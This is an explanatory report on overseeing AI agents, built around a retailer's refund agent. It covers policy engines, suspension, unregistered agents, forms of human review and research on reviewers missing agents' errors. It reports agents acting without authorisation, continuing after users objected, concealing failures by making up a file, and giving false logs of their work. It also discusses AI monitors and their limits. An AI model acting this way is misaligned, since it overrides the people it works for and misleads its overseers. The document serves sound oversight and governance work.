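Few organisations could quickly reconstruct what an agent had done. ITPro's *AI agents have a mind of their own* reports a survey of more than 380 security and technology professionals by Salt Labs, part of a company that sells security software. Only 12.5% could consistently trace an agent's full path from instruction to outcome, and more than 60% thought they would need hours or days of manual work to find out what one agent had done the day before. Half had confirmed or suspected an unauthorised action by an agent in the past year.

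An incident report at the retailer should state the loss, the agent's version and why the engine didn't prevent the harm. If no rule covered the action, the council has to write one. If the engine had the wrong facts, IT has to correct them. If the agent bypassed the engine, it shouldn't run again until someone has closed the gap. Blocked requests should also be reported when they form a pattern. Forty blocked attempts in a day to exceed the same limit cause no loss, but they suggest that the agent has a fault or that someone is attacking it.

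The power to suspend an agent should be easier to use than the power to restart it. A needless suspension takes a few hours of the retailer's staff time, whereas a delay in suspending the agent could cost up to $65,000 a day, the ceiling on automatic refunds. Any supervisor on duty might therefore be able to suspend the refund agent, while only the council's chair could restart it. Software should also suspend the agent automatically when it meets a stop condition. IT can suspend the agent by disabling its account, which works even if the agent doesn't respond to a command to stop. If the agent were using an employee's account, disabling it would lock out the employee too.

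Bain warns against relying on a stop mechanism that nobody has tested. In the Salt Labs survey, 17.5% of respondents could automatically stop an agent that began to behave unexpectedly. Stopping an agent also doesn't undo what it has already done. IDM's *AI Agent Security Gaps Widen* reports that 88% of more than 1,600 IT and security leaders could not reverse agents' actions without disrupting their systems. Rubrik, which sells recovery software, ran that survey.

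Unused agents are a less obvious risk. The same Help Net Security article that describes the METR investigation reports data from another vendor, Arrakis Security, on thousands of agents in its customers' systems. About 76% of the enabled agents had not run for 60 days but still had their access, and people outside the organisation could still start about a quarter of these dormant agents. Some of the dormant agents may run only every three months, so inactivity alone doesn't prove that an agent is abandoned. Periodic renewal makes the owner decide whether the agent is still needed. The refund agent's credentials could expire on the same day as its release approval, so that it loses access automatically if its owner has forgotten it.

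### Whether code can replace the committee

An organisation whose software enforces the rules might question whether it still needs a council. Lezgus, in *Governance as Code or Not at All*, argues from experience in a large regulated organisation that boards meeting four times a year often delay decisions by six months or more, while agents act in milliseconds. Lezgus would start by writing code to enforce the three rules whose violation would do the most damage. Bain also thinks that documents and meetings can't keep up with hundreds of agents, and points out that a platform applies its rules every time, whereas a policy document works only when someone remembers to check it.

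This is a strong argument against using meetings to check individual actions, but it doesn't show that code can decide what the rules should be. A policy engine can apply a limit of $100 or $1,000 equally well, so someone has to choose between them. Millstone and colleagues make the same point about their own system, where software could check whether rules contradicted each other but not whether they expressed what the organisation wants. According to TechTarget, a policy engine also can't interpret the law or assess effects on people's rights.

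In Tiffany and colleagues' system, a model writes a new policy for each task and no person checks it, which makes the system a harder case for the council's defenders. But the model bases the policy on the user's request without checking whether the request is appropriate. If an employee asks the agent to refund a friend $5,000, the policy will permit that refund. The researchers leave the organisation to decide which large or irreversible actions a person must confirm. A council could let a model write the detailed rules for a task, as long as those rules can only tighten the council's limits.

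Code can also apply a fixed priority when two rules conflict, but somebody has to choose that priority and be able to reverse it. Suppose one rule requires the agent to answer every complaint within a day, and another blocks external email after the agent has read a confidential file. An engine that always enforces the prohibition will leave some customers waiting, which may be the right choice. The engine can also apply a waiver to one agent and end it after 90 days, but somebody has to judge whether customer service has a good enough reason to ask for it.

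The council needs someone who can translate its decisions into code. It should also see test cases before a new rule takes effect, because a mistake in a shared rule affects every agent at once.

### Agents that nobody registered

None of this controls an agent that the retailer doesn't know about. A marketing employee can build one inside the company's customer database in an afternoon and connect it to email by clicking "allow". The data may then pass directly between two cloud services without crossing the company network, where security tools could inspect it.

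Surveys find that such agents are common, but their estimates differ. Cloud Security Alliance (2026) surveyed 418 IT and security professionals in January 2026. In the previous year, 82% had discovered agents they hadn't known about, and 41% had done so more than once, yet 68% were highly confident that they could see all their agents. The headline claim that 82% of enterprises "have unknown AI agents" overstates this result, because respondents were reporting agents they had already found. Token Security, which sells software for controlling agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

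Other surveys measured how much agent activity organisations can see now. IDM's *One in Five Firms Blind to Unsanctioned AI Agents* cites a study of 750 leaders for the software company AvePoint, in which 21.1% of organisations could not account for unsanctioned agent activity. In Rubrik's survey, only 23% claimed full visibility of their agents. These figures are compatible because a company can find one hidden agent, believe it has the problem under control and still lack a complete list of its agents.

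Counts of agents are more informative than confidence, but rarer. When the biotechnology company Owkin searched its systems in a pilot project, it found more than three times as many agents as its inventory listed, according to FrenchWeb's *L’IA crée son propre Shadow IT*. That result covers only one company. Infosecurity Magazine's *Four in Five AI Tools Run with No IT Oversight, Research Finds* reports a broader finding from the vendor Reco, that 80% of AI tools run without IT oversight, but this figure covers all AI tools, many of which are not agents.

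The retailer can look for hidden agents by listing the connections that employees have granted to outside services and the automations inside its office software. It can also give employees a reason to register their agents by having the payment system accept requests only from registered agents and from staff who confirm each payment in person. An unregistered agent then can't issue refunds, even with an employee's password. It could still read any customer records the employee can, so the retailer would need similar controls on those. Faster approval for low-risk agents would also help, because an employee who expects to wait three months for the council has a good reason not to request approval.

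## Where does human review of an agent's outputs fit?

What human review can achieve depends largely on whether it happens before, during or after the agent's work. For example, when a retailer's policy engine escalates a $240 refund, a person must decide whether to pay it. By then, the agent may have paid hundreds of smaller refunds that nobody has read. The reviewer can still refuse the $240 refund, but can only look for mistakes in the ones already paid.

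### Five forms of output review

| Form | What the reviewer does | Harm it can prevent | What it can only discover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan approval | Approves or edits the agent's intended steps | A wrong aim or method | Mistakes in carrying out the plan |
| Action approval | Decides on one action while the agent waits | That action | Harm from earlier steps that needed no consent |
| Handling escalated cases | Decides cases that the agent or other software has set aside | Harm in cases that look unusual | Mistakes that looked ordinary, usually through a complaint |
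| Sampling afterwards | Checks some of the finished work | Repeats of a mistake, if someone fixes the cause | The mistakes in the sample |
| Watching with power to stop | Follows the agent's work and interrupts it | Harm from the remaining steps | Harm from the steps already taken |

Plan approval is most useful when one bad decision would affect many cases. Suppose a courier strike delays the retailer's deliveries, and the agent proposes to refund a $5 delivery charge on 400 orders. A supervisor who reads the plan may notice that 150 of those customers had free delivery. But the supervisor can't tell from the plan if the agent later enters $50 instead of $5 on some orders. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) likewise notes that users who approve a high-level plan can't catch an error in a single command.

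A reviewer who approves each action could catch a payment for the wrong amount, because they see the exact payment before it is sent. But a reviewer who sees one request at a time may miss a harmful combination of actions, and can't undo a step that needed no approval, such as reading a confidential file. The agent also has to ask before it does anything irreversible. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* describes a request made afterward as notification rather than control.

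*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes checkpoints, where the agent always stops for review, from escalations, where the agent stops because of its own assessment of the case. Checkpoints suit steps that need review whatever the agent produces. Escalation suits work where the agent handles some inputs badly and nobody can list those inputs beforehand. However, an agent that confidently misreads a complaint has no reason to escalate it. Software outside the agent can help. In the design in *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), the program that coordinates the work can request a review when it detects unusual behaviour or accumulating costs.

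Reviewing a sample of finished cases can't prevent errors in those cases, but it can show how often the agent is wrong in cases that nobody thought worth stopping. Watching the agent as it works suits long tasks. A person could follow it through 400 refunds and stop it after a few wrong amounts, but could not stop a single payment that takes half a second. Anthropic found that experienced users of its agents approved more actions automatically but also interrupted more often, so some may have moved from approving each action to watching the agent work.

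People often combine these forms of oversight. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers, found that they plan with the agent, watch it work and correct its results. They also set its limits before handing over a task, which a council's written policy can do for a whole organisation.

### Matching the form to the task

The council should choose a form of human review for each type of action, as Dayos did with its IT requests. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) treats autonomy as a setting that an organisation can adjust for each task and tool. The choice depends on the action's impact, whether anyone can reverse it, how soon it has to happen, and whether a person could recognise an error.

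IMDA's framework recommends approval checkpoints for four kinds of action:

- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or making a final medical or legal decision
- irreversible actions, such as deleting data permanently, sending messages or making payments
- unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median
- actions that a user has chosen to approve, such as purchases above a certain amount

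A simple rule in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) covers similar ground:

escalate if p < τ, or a ∈ I, or c > B

Here p is the estimated chance that the agent will succeed, τ is the lowest acceptable chance, a is the action, I is the set of irreversible actions, c is the cost and B is the most the agent may spend alone. For the refund agent, B is $100. But if payments count as irreversible, the rule escalates every refund, even one for $5. The council would have to leave small refunds out of I and use the spending limits to contain losses. If the agent supplies p, the rule will also miss cases where the agent is confident but wrong.

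Some actions must happen too quickly for a person to approve them first, even when the stakes are high. OMB's memorandum gives the example of an automated safety mechanism that must act at once to prevent harm. Requiring a person's consent would defeat the mechanism's purpose, but the agency must still decide how to oversee it.

If a reviewer can't recognise an error, requiring their approval delays the work without protecting against the error. IMDA warns that people who have agents write software for them may lack the expertise to judge the code. In such cases, the council could require a more expert reviewer or replace the review with a test. If neither would reveal a serious error, the council should narrow the agent's task or refuse to allow it.

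The retailer might assign its reviews like this:

| Task | Impact | Can staff reverse it? | Can it wait? | Could a reviewer recognise an error? | Form of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund above $100 | Moderate | Often not | For a few hours | Yes, from the order record | Action approval |
| Refund up to $100 | Small each time, large in total | Often not | Customers expect it at once | Yes | Sampling, with a daily ceiling |
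| Refund a charge on 400 orders | Large if the plan is wrong | Often not | Yes | Yes, in the plan and the first payments | Plan approval, then watching |
| Pause refunds to an account that a thief may be using | Moderate | Yes | No | Yes, after contacting the customer | A check of every case afterwards |
| Score claims for fraud from hundreds of signals | Large in total | Partly | Yes | Rarely, from one case | Tests against known outcomes before anyone relies on the scores |

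### The refund agent's 2,000 daily decisions

A customer service supervisor reviews the 100 daily decisions on amounts above $100 before they take effect. These should include the agent's proposed refusals. The policy engine intercepts only payments, so without a separate rule a wrongly refused $240 claim might never reach a supervisor.

The other 1,900 decisions take effect at once, and a reviewer checks a random 50 of them the next morning. Suppose a change to the product catalogue makes the agent get 2% of these decisions wrong, or 38 a day. One day's sample has about a 64% chance of including at least one error, and three days' samples about 95%. By then the agent has made 114 wrong decisions. A flaw that affects one decision in 10,000 would appear in the sample only about once in 200 days. Sampling therefore can't replace the $100 limit and the $65,000 daily ceiling, which restrict the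 loss before anyone finds the cause.

The reviewer could also check 20 decisions that seem more likely to be wrong, such as refunds just under $100 or refusals of messages in poor English. This would probably uncover more errors per case. But the retailer should leave these cases out when it estimates the agent's error rate, because they would make the agent look worse than it is.

### Approval features of agent platforms

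Many agent platforms can already pause an agent for a person's decision. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, lets developers require approval for particular tools, and a reviewer can approve, edit or reject each request. Amazon's Bedrock Agents offers a simple confirmation and a "return of control" that lets a person change the details of an action or add information first. OpenAI designed Operator, an agent that worked through a web browser, to ask for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences. On sensitive sites such as email, the user had to watch it work, and it declined some high-risk tasks.

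Letting supervisors edit an agent's proposals is valuable for refunds. If the agent proposes $240 and the customer is owed $140, a supervisor can correct the amount without starting again. The correction also gives the council more information than a rejection alone would.

How long an approval lasts matters as much as who gives it. In the Tencent case study published by IMDA, the company's coding assistant can read files without approval. Permission to edit files lasts for one session, but permission to run a type of command can be permanent within a project. Permanent permission saves programmers many interruptions, but it turns approval of one action into a standing rule. If the refund software had an "always allow" button, a busy supervisor could use it to cancel the council's $100 limit. The retailer should remove that option or limit it to cases the council has defined.

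### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must enable the overseers, as appropriate, to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking
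- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems to suit each system's risks, autonomy and context, so it doesn't generally require a person to approve every action. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though law enforcement and border control can be exempt.

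Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that an amendment postponing most of the high-risk rules took effect on 27 July. Under the amended text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the article will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI covered by the product-safety laws in Annex I. A system already in use on the relevant date is covered only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. This could give a company a reason not to improve an old recruitment agent. The refund agent probably falls outside the high-risk category.

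The law also divides responsibility for oversight, which may limit its effect. Article 14 mostly sets out what the provider must build, while the European Commission's *Article 26* requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to competent, trained people with the authority and support to do it. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the focus on providers neglects how design and context cause people to rely too much on a system. For example, a provider can warn a supervisor about automation bias but can't control whether the retailer using the system gives that supervisor 100 cases a day or 500.

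Singapore's approval checkpoints are voluntary, while US federal agencies have firmer duties under M-25-21. OMB states that a use can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision, so an agency can't avoid the safeguards for high-impact uses by adding a reviewer. If a benefits officer accepts nearly every refusal that an agent recommends, the agency will struggle to argue that the recommendation isn't a principal basis for the decision.

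For high-impact uses, OMB requires suitable human oversight and periodic training for the people who operate the system. Where appropriate, people affected by a decision must also have access to a timely human review and a chance to appeal. An appeal can reveal a wrong refusal that the agent didn't escalate and reviewers didn't sample. The memorandum doesn't bind the retailer, but the retailer could give customers the same option.

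### What makes a review real

A supervisor can click "approve" without checking anything. To review an agent's outputs properly, the supervisor needs competence, time, independent evidence, the authority to refuse, and protection from punishment for refusing.

A competent reviewer knows both the work and the agent's typical mistakes. IMDA recommends training reviewers to recognise failures such as an agent relying on an outdated policy. In its case study of X0PA, a recruitment software company, people make the shortlisting and final selection decisions, and the company trains them to notice when an agent has misread an unusual career path. A refund supervisor needs to know the returns policy well enough to decide a case without the agent.

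Reviewers also need enough time. At four minutes each, 100 requests take nearly seven hours, so a supervisor with other duties could not review them all properly. *Agent-Native Applications* warns that review quality can fall when requests are too frequent or rushed. Clear requests help, and IMDA wants them to be short and to state the risk, without long logs or raw data. For high-risk actions, IMDA suggests that reviewers record a reason whether they approve or reject.

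A short request is risky if the agent writes it. An agent that has mistaken one order for another will probably repeat the mistake in its summary, so the supervisor will see a consistent but false account. The agent's recorded reasoning doesn't solve this, since IMDA notes that it may not faithfully explain what the agent did. The retailer's software should fetch the customer's message, the order, the warehouse scan and earlier refunds directly from their sources and show them beside the proposed payment. Reviewers could also decide what they would pay before they see the agent's figure.

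Finding the right evidence is harder when an agent has worked for hours. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) studies AI monitors that search an agent's work for choices a person should verify. In one set of tests, the researchers altered programs so that they still passed their existing tests but no longer matched their documentation. One program accepted answers with a similar meaning where it should have required an exact match. The researchers' method, which groups related evidence and links it to its source, improved the monitors' results in most comparisons across eight models. In real coding sessions, however, the best score for identifying the choice that a user later objected to was only 0.52 out of 1. Such a monitor could help a reviewer find evidence, but the reviewer shouldn't assume it has found every important choice.

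The authority to refuse has to include some practical power over what happens next. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* lists the ability to reject or change a plan, pause the work, revoke the agent's credentials and restore a safe state. At the retailer, the supervisors' authority includes suspending the refund agent.

Reviewers with full authority may still be afraid to use it. If the retailer judges supervisors by how quickly they clear the queue, each refusal slows them down and may lead to an argument with a customer. Equinet's *Directive Summary Platform Work Directive* (2024) describes an EU law on work arranged through digital platforms, such as food delivery. It requires qualified staff to monitor and evaluate the automated systems that manage workers, and gives those staff special protection from adverse treatment. Article 26 of the AI Act does not include such protection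 in its list of what overseers need. The retailer could leave refusals out of supervisors' productivity targets and have someone outside customer service investigate complaints of pressure. It should also avoid blaming supervisors only for wrong approvals, or they may refuse valid claims to protect themselves.

### From review results to policy

Correcting a refund in one customer's file fixes only that refund. To find common causes, the retailer needs to record why supervisors refused or changed each request, such as wrong facts, a wrong amount, suspected fraud or an unclear policy. The risk specialist, rather than customer service, should compile the results for the council.

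Suppose supervisors review 3,000 refund requests in a month and refuse or change 120 (4%). In 70 of those, the customer had bought a discounted bundle and the agent tried to refund the full price of one item. The same error probably affects refunds up to $100, which nobody approves in advance. The council could require approval for bundle refunds of any size until the product team has corrected and retested the agent.

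Review results can also justify giving the agent more autonomy, but they are easy to misread. Suppose 900 of the month's requests were for $100 to $120 and involved goods the warehouse had already received, and supervisors approved 897 of them. The agent may be very good at these cases, or the supervisors may have stopped checking. IMDA treats a low rate of rejections and changes as a possible sign of rubber-stamping, and very short response times as a sign of automation bias or fatigue. It also suggests looking for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from everyone else's.

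Before raising the limit, the council could ask the risk specialist to decide 300 of the approved cases again without seeing the earlier answers. If the specialist finds no errors, the true error rate is probably below 1%. A higher spending limit is a material change under the retailer's policy, so the council would still have to issue a new release approval.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes adding a person's correction to the information an agent is working from, so that the agent can change its plan. This is useful within one case, but if the agent also applies the correction to later customers, one supervisor's judgement becomes an unwritten policy that the council has never seen. The retailer should keep each correction within its original case until someone has approved it for wider use.

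The EU's rules for platform work offer a model for what should follow a serious error. Under the text on EUR-Lex, a platform whose decision has infringed a worker's rights must correct it within two weeks or, if it can't, offer compensation. The platform must also take steps to avoid such decisions in future, including, if appropriate, changing the automated system or ending its use. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to put these rules into national law. The retailer could give its council a similar deadline to change the policy, order a correction to the agent, suspend the agent or record why none of these is necessary.

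## How well do human reviewers catch an agent's errors?

A supervisor who has enough time, independent evidence and the authority to refuse can still approve a wrong refund. In experiments from 2026, people who checked agents' work caught roughly one-seventh to two-thirds of the errors, depending on the task and how the researchers ran the test. Many who missed an error were confident in the result.

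### What earlier research found

Psychologists studied how people supervise machines long before language models existed. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that automation bias can lead a person to follow wrong advice or to overlook a problem because the machine didn't flag it. In 2010, Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed studies from aviation, medicine and the military. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), they traced the bias to limited attention and found that people were especially likely to skip their own checks when they had a lot else to think about.

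Reviewers can be much less accurate when an AI's suggestion is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The researchers invented the suggestions and chose how many would be wrong, so the figures don't predict how radiologists would do with a real product.

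Experts seem less susceptible to automation bias when doing their own kind of work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake or expertise in the task, while all four that found no bias used experts on tasks from their own field. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants from the US military academy at West Point were less likely than the general public to follow wrong AI advice on an easy identification task.

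In 2024 Vaccaro and co-authors combined the results of 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, the person and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) cites this finding as a warning about badly designed review. Review could still be useful. If the retailer's supervisors judge refunds better than its agent does, the supervisors and agent together could do worse than the supervisors alone but still better than the agent alone.

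### People checking agents

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people who knew Python to build small functions with a coding agent. Each person did six tasks: two where the agent's code was correct, two where it visibly failed an automatic check, and two where it passed the check but contained a hidden defect. The researchers had told everyone that the check covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects with results (39%). In 79% of the cases they didn't fix, they rated their confidence in the code at four or five out of five.

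In 65 of the 71 cases, participants went beyond the compulsory check, but often in ways that could not have revealed the defect. In the billing task, for example, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them from a customer's charges. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily expose this, and neither would asking the agent to review its own work. Entering a charge and an equal refund would expose it, because the balance should be zero. Participants produced evidence that revealed the defect in 35 cases, but in five of those they didn't recognise what it meant. They fixed 75% of the defects in the billing task but only 8% in another task, so the average of 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose.

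A much larger experiment found a lower rate. In Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers used the company's coding agent, which asked permission before running commands. Partway through each session, the software replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that testers had approved. Testers refused six that the check had allowed.

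Anthropic published these results to support its decision to replace most permission requests with the automated check. The testers also had no projects of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than an engineer responsible for a company's live database. But they knew somebody was evaluating them, though not what for, which might have made them more careful than usual.

People without a software background did better in a study of everyday tasks. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had participants supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks participants had set and seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. The 34 people who had to approve or reject each action allowed 94% of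 the necessary ones and 40% of the others. No real money or messages were at stake in this study either, and some participants may have approved the lounge pass because they wanted it.

Another group in Yan's study first wrote standing rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting files, and could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so they still received about 11 requests each during the day, compared with 18 for the group that decided on every action individually. They blocked 40% of the unnecessary actions, while the other group blocked 60%. Their "never" rules blocked all 31 of the unnecessary actions they covered, without anyone having to review them.

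Even a reviewer who notices an error may be unable to prevent the harm. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies 695 incidents. In 60, the chance to intervene passed before anyone could act. In another 42, someone tried to intervene or take over and failed. In 25 of those 42, the agent carried on or went further after the user objected. The incidents are not a representative sample, so these counts are weak evidence of how common such failures are. But they show why a supervisor's refusal should take effect in the policy engine and not depend on the agent obeying it.

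### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias affects even people who have learned about AI's mistakes. NEJM Clinician describes a trial in which 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. Researchers inserted serious errors into the advice for one randomly chosen group, and that group's diagnostic scores were significantly lower. The trial took place in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, according to its preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. It had no untrained group, so it can't show how much worse the physicians would have done without the course.

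Correcting an error also takes effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed labels that an AI system had suggested. They were less likely to correct a wrong label if doing so meant extra work or if they viewed AI favourably. If the retailer's supervisors can approve a refund with one click but must fill in a form to reject it, the software encourages approval.

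A second cause is loss of skill. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation": the more work a machine takes over, the less practice people get at the work they must do when it fails. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies this to agents and concludes that "oversight degrades the overseer". It cites studies linking AI use to weaker analysis and vigilance, but it is a position paper and reports no experiment of its own.

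The evidence that reviewers' skill matters is stronger than the evidence that agents erode it. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, beginners fixed 17% of hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with agents made no measurable difference. The retailer should therefore value knowledge of refunds above practice with the software. It may also have a problem in five years, when some supervisors will never have decided a refund without an agent.

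Reviewers also depend on the agent's account of its work. In one of the studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, a participant used a web-browsing agent to order a pizza and some side dishes. The agent's log listed three items in the basket, and the participant believed it, but the browser showed only two. Another task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent had estimated a child's price that it couldn't find, and only three of those participants noticed.

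In a follow-up study, people who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's steps had looked reasonable, but an agent can carry out a reasonable step wrongly. Mitchell and colleagues add that agents sometimes conceal failures, for example by making up a file they could not obtain. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 115 people who use coding agents. Although 73% thought they fully understood what their agent did, 63% sometimes doubted that it was doing what it claimed.

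The last cause is that errors are rare. A refund supervisor may approve 99 correct decisions before a wrong one arrives, and each correct one makes the next check seem less necessary. Dissanayake and colleagues found some evidence that attention fades quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but only one of 11 when a single correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. Two-thirds of the tasks in that experiment contained some kind of defect. If people relax after one success even when defects are that common, they will probably miss a larger share of errors in work that is nearly always right.

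### How the design of agents weakens supervision

Mitchell and colleagues, two of whom work at the AI company Hugging Face, argue that developers make these problems worse by designing agents around the agent's task instead of the reviewer's. A person using an agent usually has to both get something done and check that the agent does it safely. Wanting to get it done gives the person a reason to approve the agent's actions, and approval fatigue makes approving them even easier.

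Even a conscientious reviewer has trouble finding the relevant facts. An agent produces reasoning, plans, tool requests and results quickly, and may spread them over several components. The reviewer has to keep track of the goal, what the agent has already done and what its next step could affect. Most interfaces were not built for that. They show the agent's output in the order it was produced, followed by an approval prompt. The refund supervisor might see two pages about how the agent interpreted a complaint, but not the line from the warehouse showing that the parcel never came back.

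Mitchell and colleagues also worry that agents could learn from careless approvals. Developers often use people's approval to judge and train models. If tired reviewers approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, training may reward agents for confident summaries rather than correct work, which would make the next generation's errors harder to spot. This is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues don't show that it has happened. An organisation can reduce the risk by training its agents only on decisions that a second person has checked.

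### What an approval rate can and cannot show

Suppose 1% of the refund agent's 2,000 daily decisions are wrong, and reviewers check every decision. If they catch 60% of the errors, they stop 12 a day and miss eight, or 2,920 a year. If they catch 39%, the rate in the programming study, they miss about 12 a day. If they catch 13.6%, the rate in Anthropic's experiment, they miss about 17. Neither rate comes from refunds, so the retailer would have to measure its own.

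It could not do so by counting approvals, as four imaginary reviewers of the same 2,000 decisions show:

| Reviewer | Wrong decisions caught, of 20 | Correct decisions rejected, of 1,980 | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 20 | 0 | 99% |
| Catches 60% of errors and wrongly rejects 1% of correct decisions | 12 | about 20 | 98.4% |
| Rejects 60 decisions at random | about 1 | about 59 | 97% |
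| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100% |

The perfect reviewer has a higher approval rate than the reviewer who rejects at random, and its rate differs by only one percentage point from that of the reviewer who checks nothing. The reviewer who rejects at random also rejects more correct decisions than wrong ones, so some customers would wait longer for money they were owed.

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission requests, up from 93% in its earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. It takes this as a sign that many people click without reading. That may be true, but careful users would approve about the same share if 97% of the requests were harmless. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. This shows they are willing to say no, but people reject plans for many reasons, including a change of mind, and a plan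 in plain English is easier to judge than a technical command. The approval rate also excludes actions that no longer need consent, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission requests switched off.

Surveys give some support to Anthropic's interpretation. Salerno and colleagues asked developers how they handle permission requests. Of the 107 who answered, 48% said they read the requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, but 77% said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. Developers may therefore be careless on average but reasonably careful with the requests that matter most, though people tend to overstate how careful they are.

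A low approval rate doesn't prove that review is good either. In Yan's experiment, the people who decided on every action approved about 73% of them, a much lower share than Anthropic's users did, but they still approved 40% of the actions that went beyond the task. The retailer needs to know how many of the wrong decisions its supervisors reject. It can measure this only if it knows the right answers, either by having a specialist decide a sample of cases again or by planting the errors itself.

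### When review makes a flawed system acceptable

In 2022 Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. Green argued that people mostly can't do the oversight these policies ask of them, and that requiring it makes it easier to adopt systems that officials should have rejected. An agency can answer complaints about a faulty algorithm by pointing to the person who makes the final decision. That person is also the obvious one to blame when the algorithm causes harm, even though managers chose the system and a supplier built it.

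The same reasoning could apply to the refund agent. Suppose it gets 1% of its decisions wrong, and the council will tolerate 0.5%. The product team offers to have supervisors check every decision and assumes they will catch 60% of the errors. That would leave an error rate of 0.4%, so the agent passes. If supervisors actually catch only 39%, the rate is about 0.6%, and the agent should have failed. Customers would be the first to discover this, and a supervisor would have approved each wrong refund.

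Shadman Zafar, who runs an investment firm, holds a similar view. In TechTarget's *Who owns AI's decisions?*, he calls human-in-the-loop "the French fries of AI governance", meaning that it comforts organisations and lets them avoid the hard work of designing proper controls.

Green proposes that before an institution adopts a system, it should have to show that an algorithm is suitable for the decision at all and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. A council already has the power to demand both at release approval. It could refuse to count human review as a safeguard until a pilot had measured how many errors the reviewers catch.

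Defenders of human review accept much of the evidence but draw a different conclusion. Mitchell and colleagues cite Green's work and agree that policies rarely address whether reviewers can do what the rules expect. But they argue that testing before release has limits, so somebody has to judge an agent's actions in use. They see poor results as a reason to support reviewers better.

People may also catch errors that software misses. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) records who found each error when a person and several AI agents ran three scientific experiments together. The person caught only 12%, 12% and 26% of the specialised agents' errors, but these were often ones that required scientific judgement. Agents tended to find errors by reading code and logs, while the person looked at the graphs and saw, for instance, that some results rested on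 measurements with no valid peak. A reviewer who catches a small share of errors can still be valuable if nobody else would have found them.

In some tasks, only a person can say what counts as an error. Participants in the studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues often changed their minds about what they wanted as the agent worked, and disagreed about which answers were good enough. With refunds, the policy usually settles what a customer is owed, so the case for checking every refund is weaker than the case for checking, say, an agent's letter to a bereaved customer.

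Green's objection is strongest against a rule that accepts any human check as sufficient. It is much weaker if the organisation measures how well the check works and would reject the agent if the result were too poor. Blame is harder to deal with, but the retailer could record in the release approval how many errors it expects supervisors to miss. The official who accepted the remaining risk would then be responsible for those misses, and a supervisor would be responsible only for carelessness.

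### Making each check better

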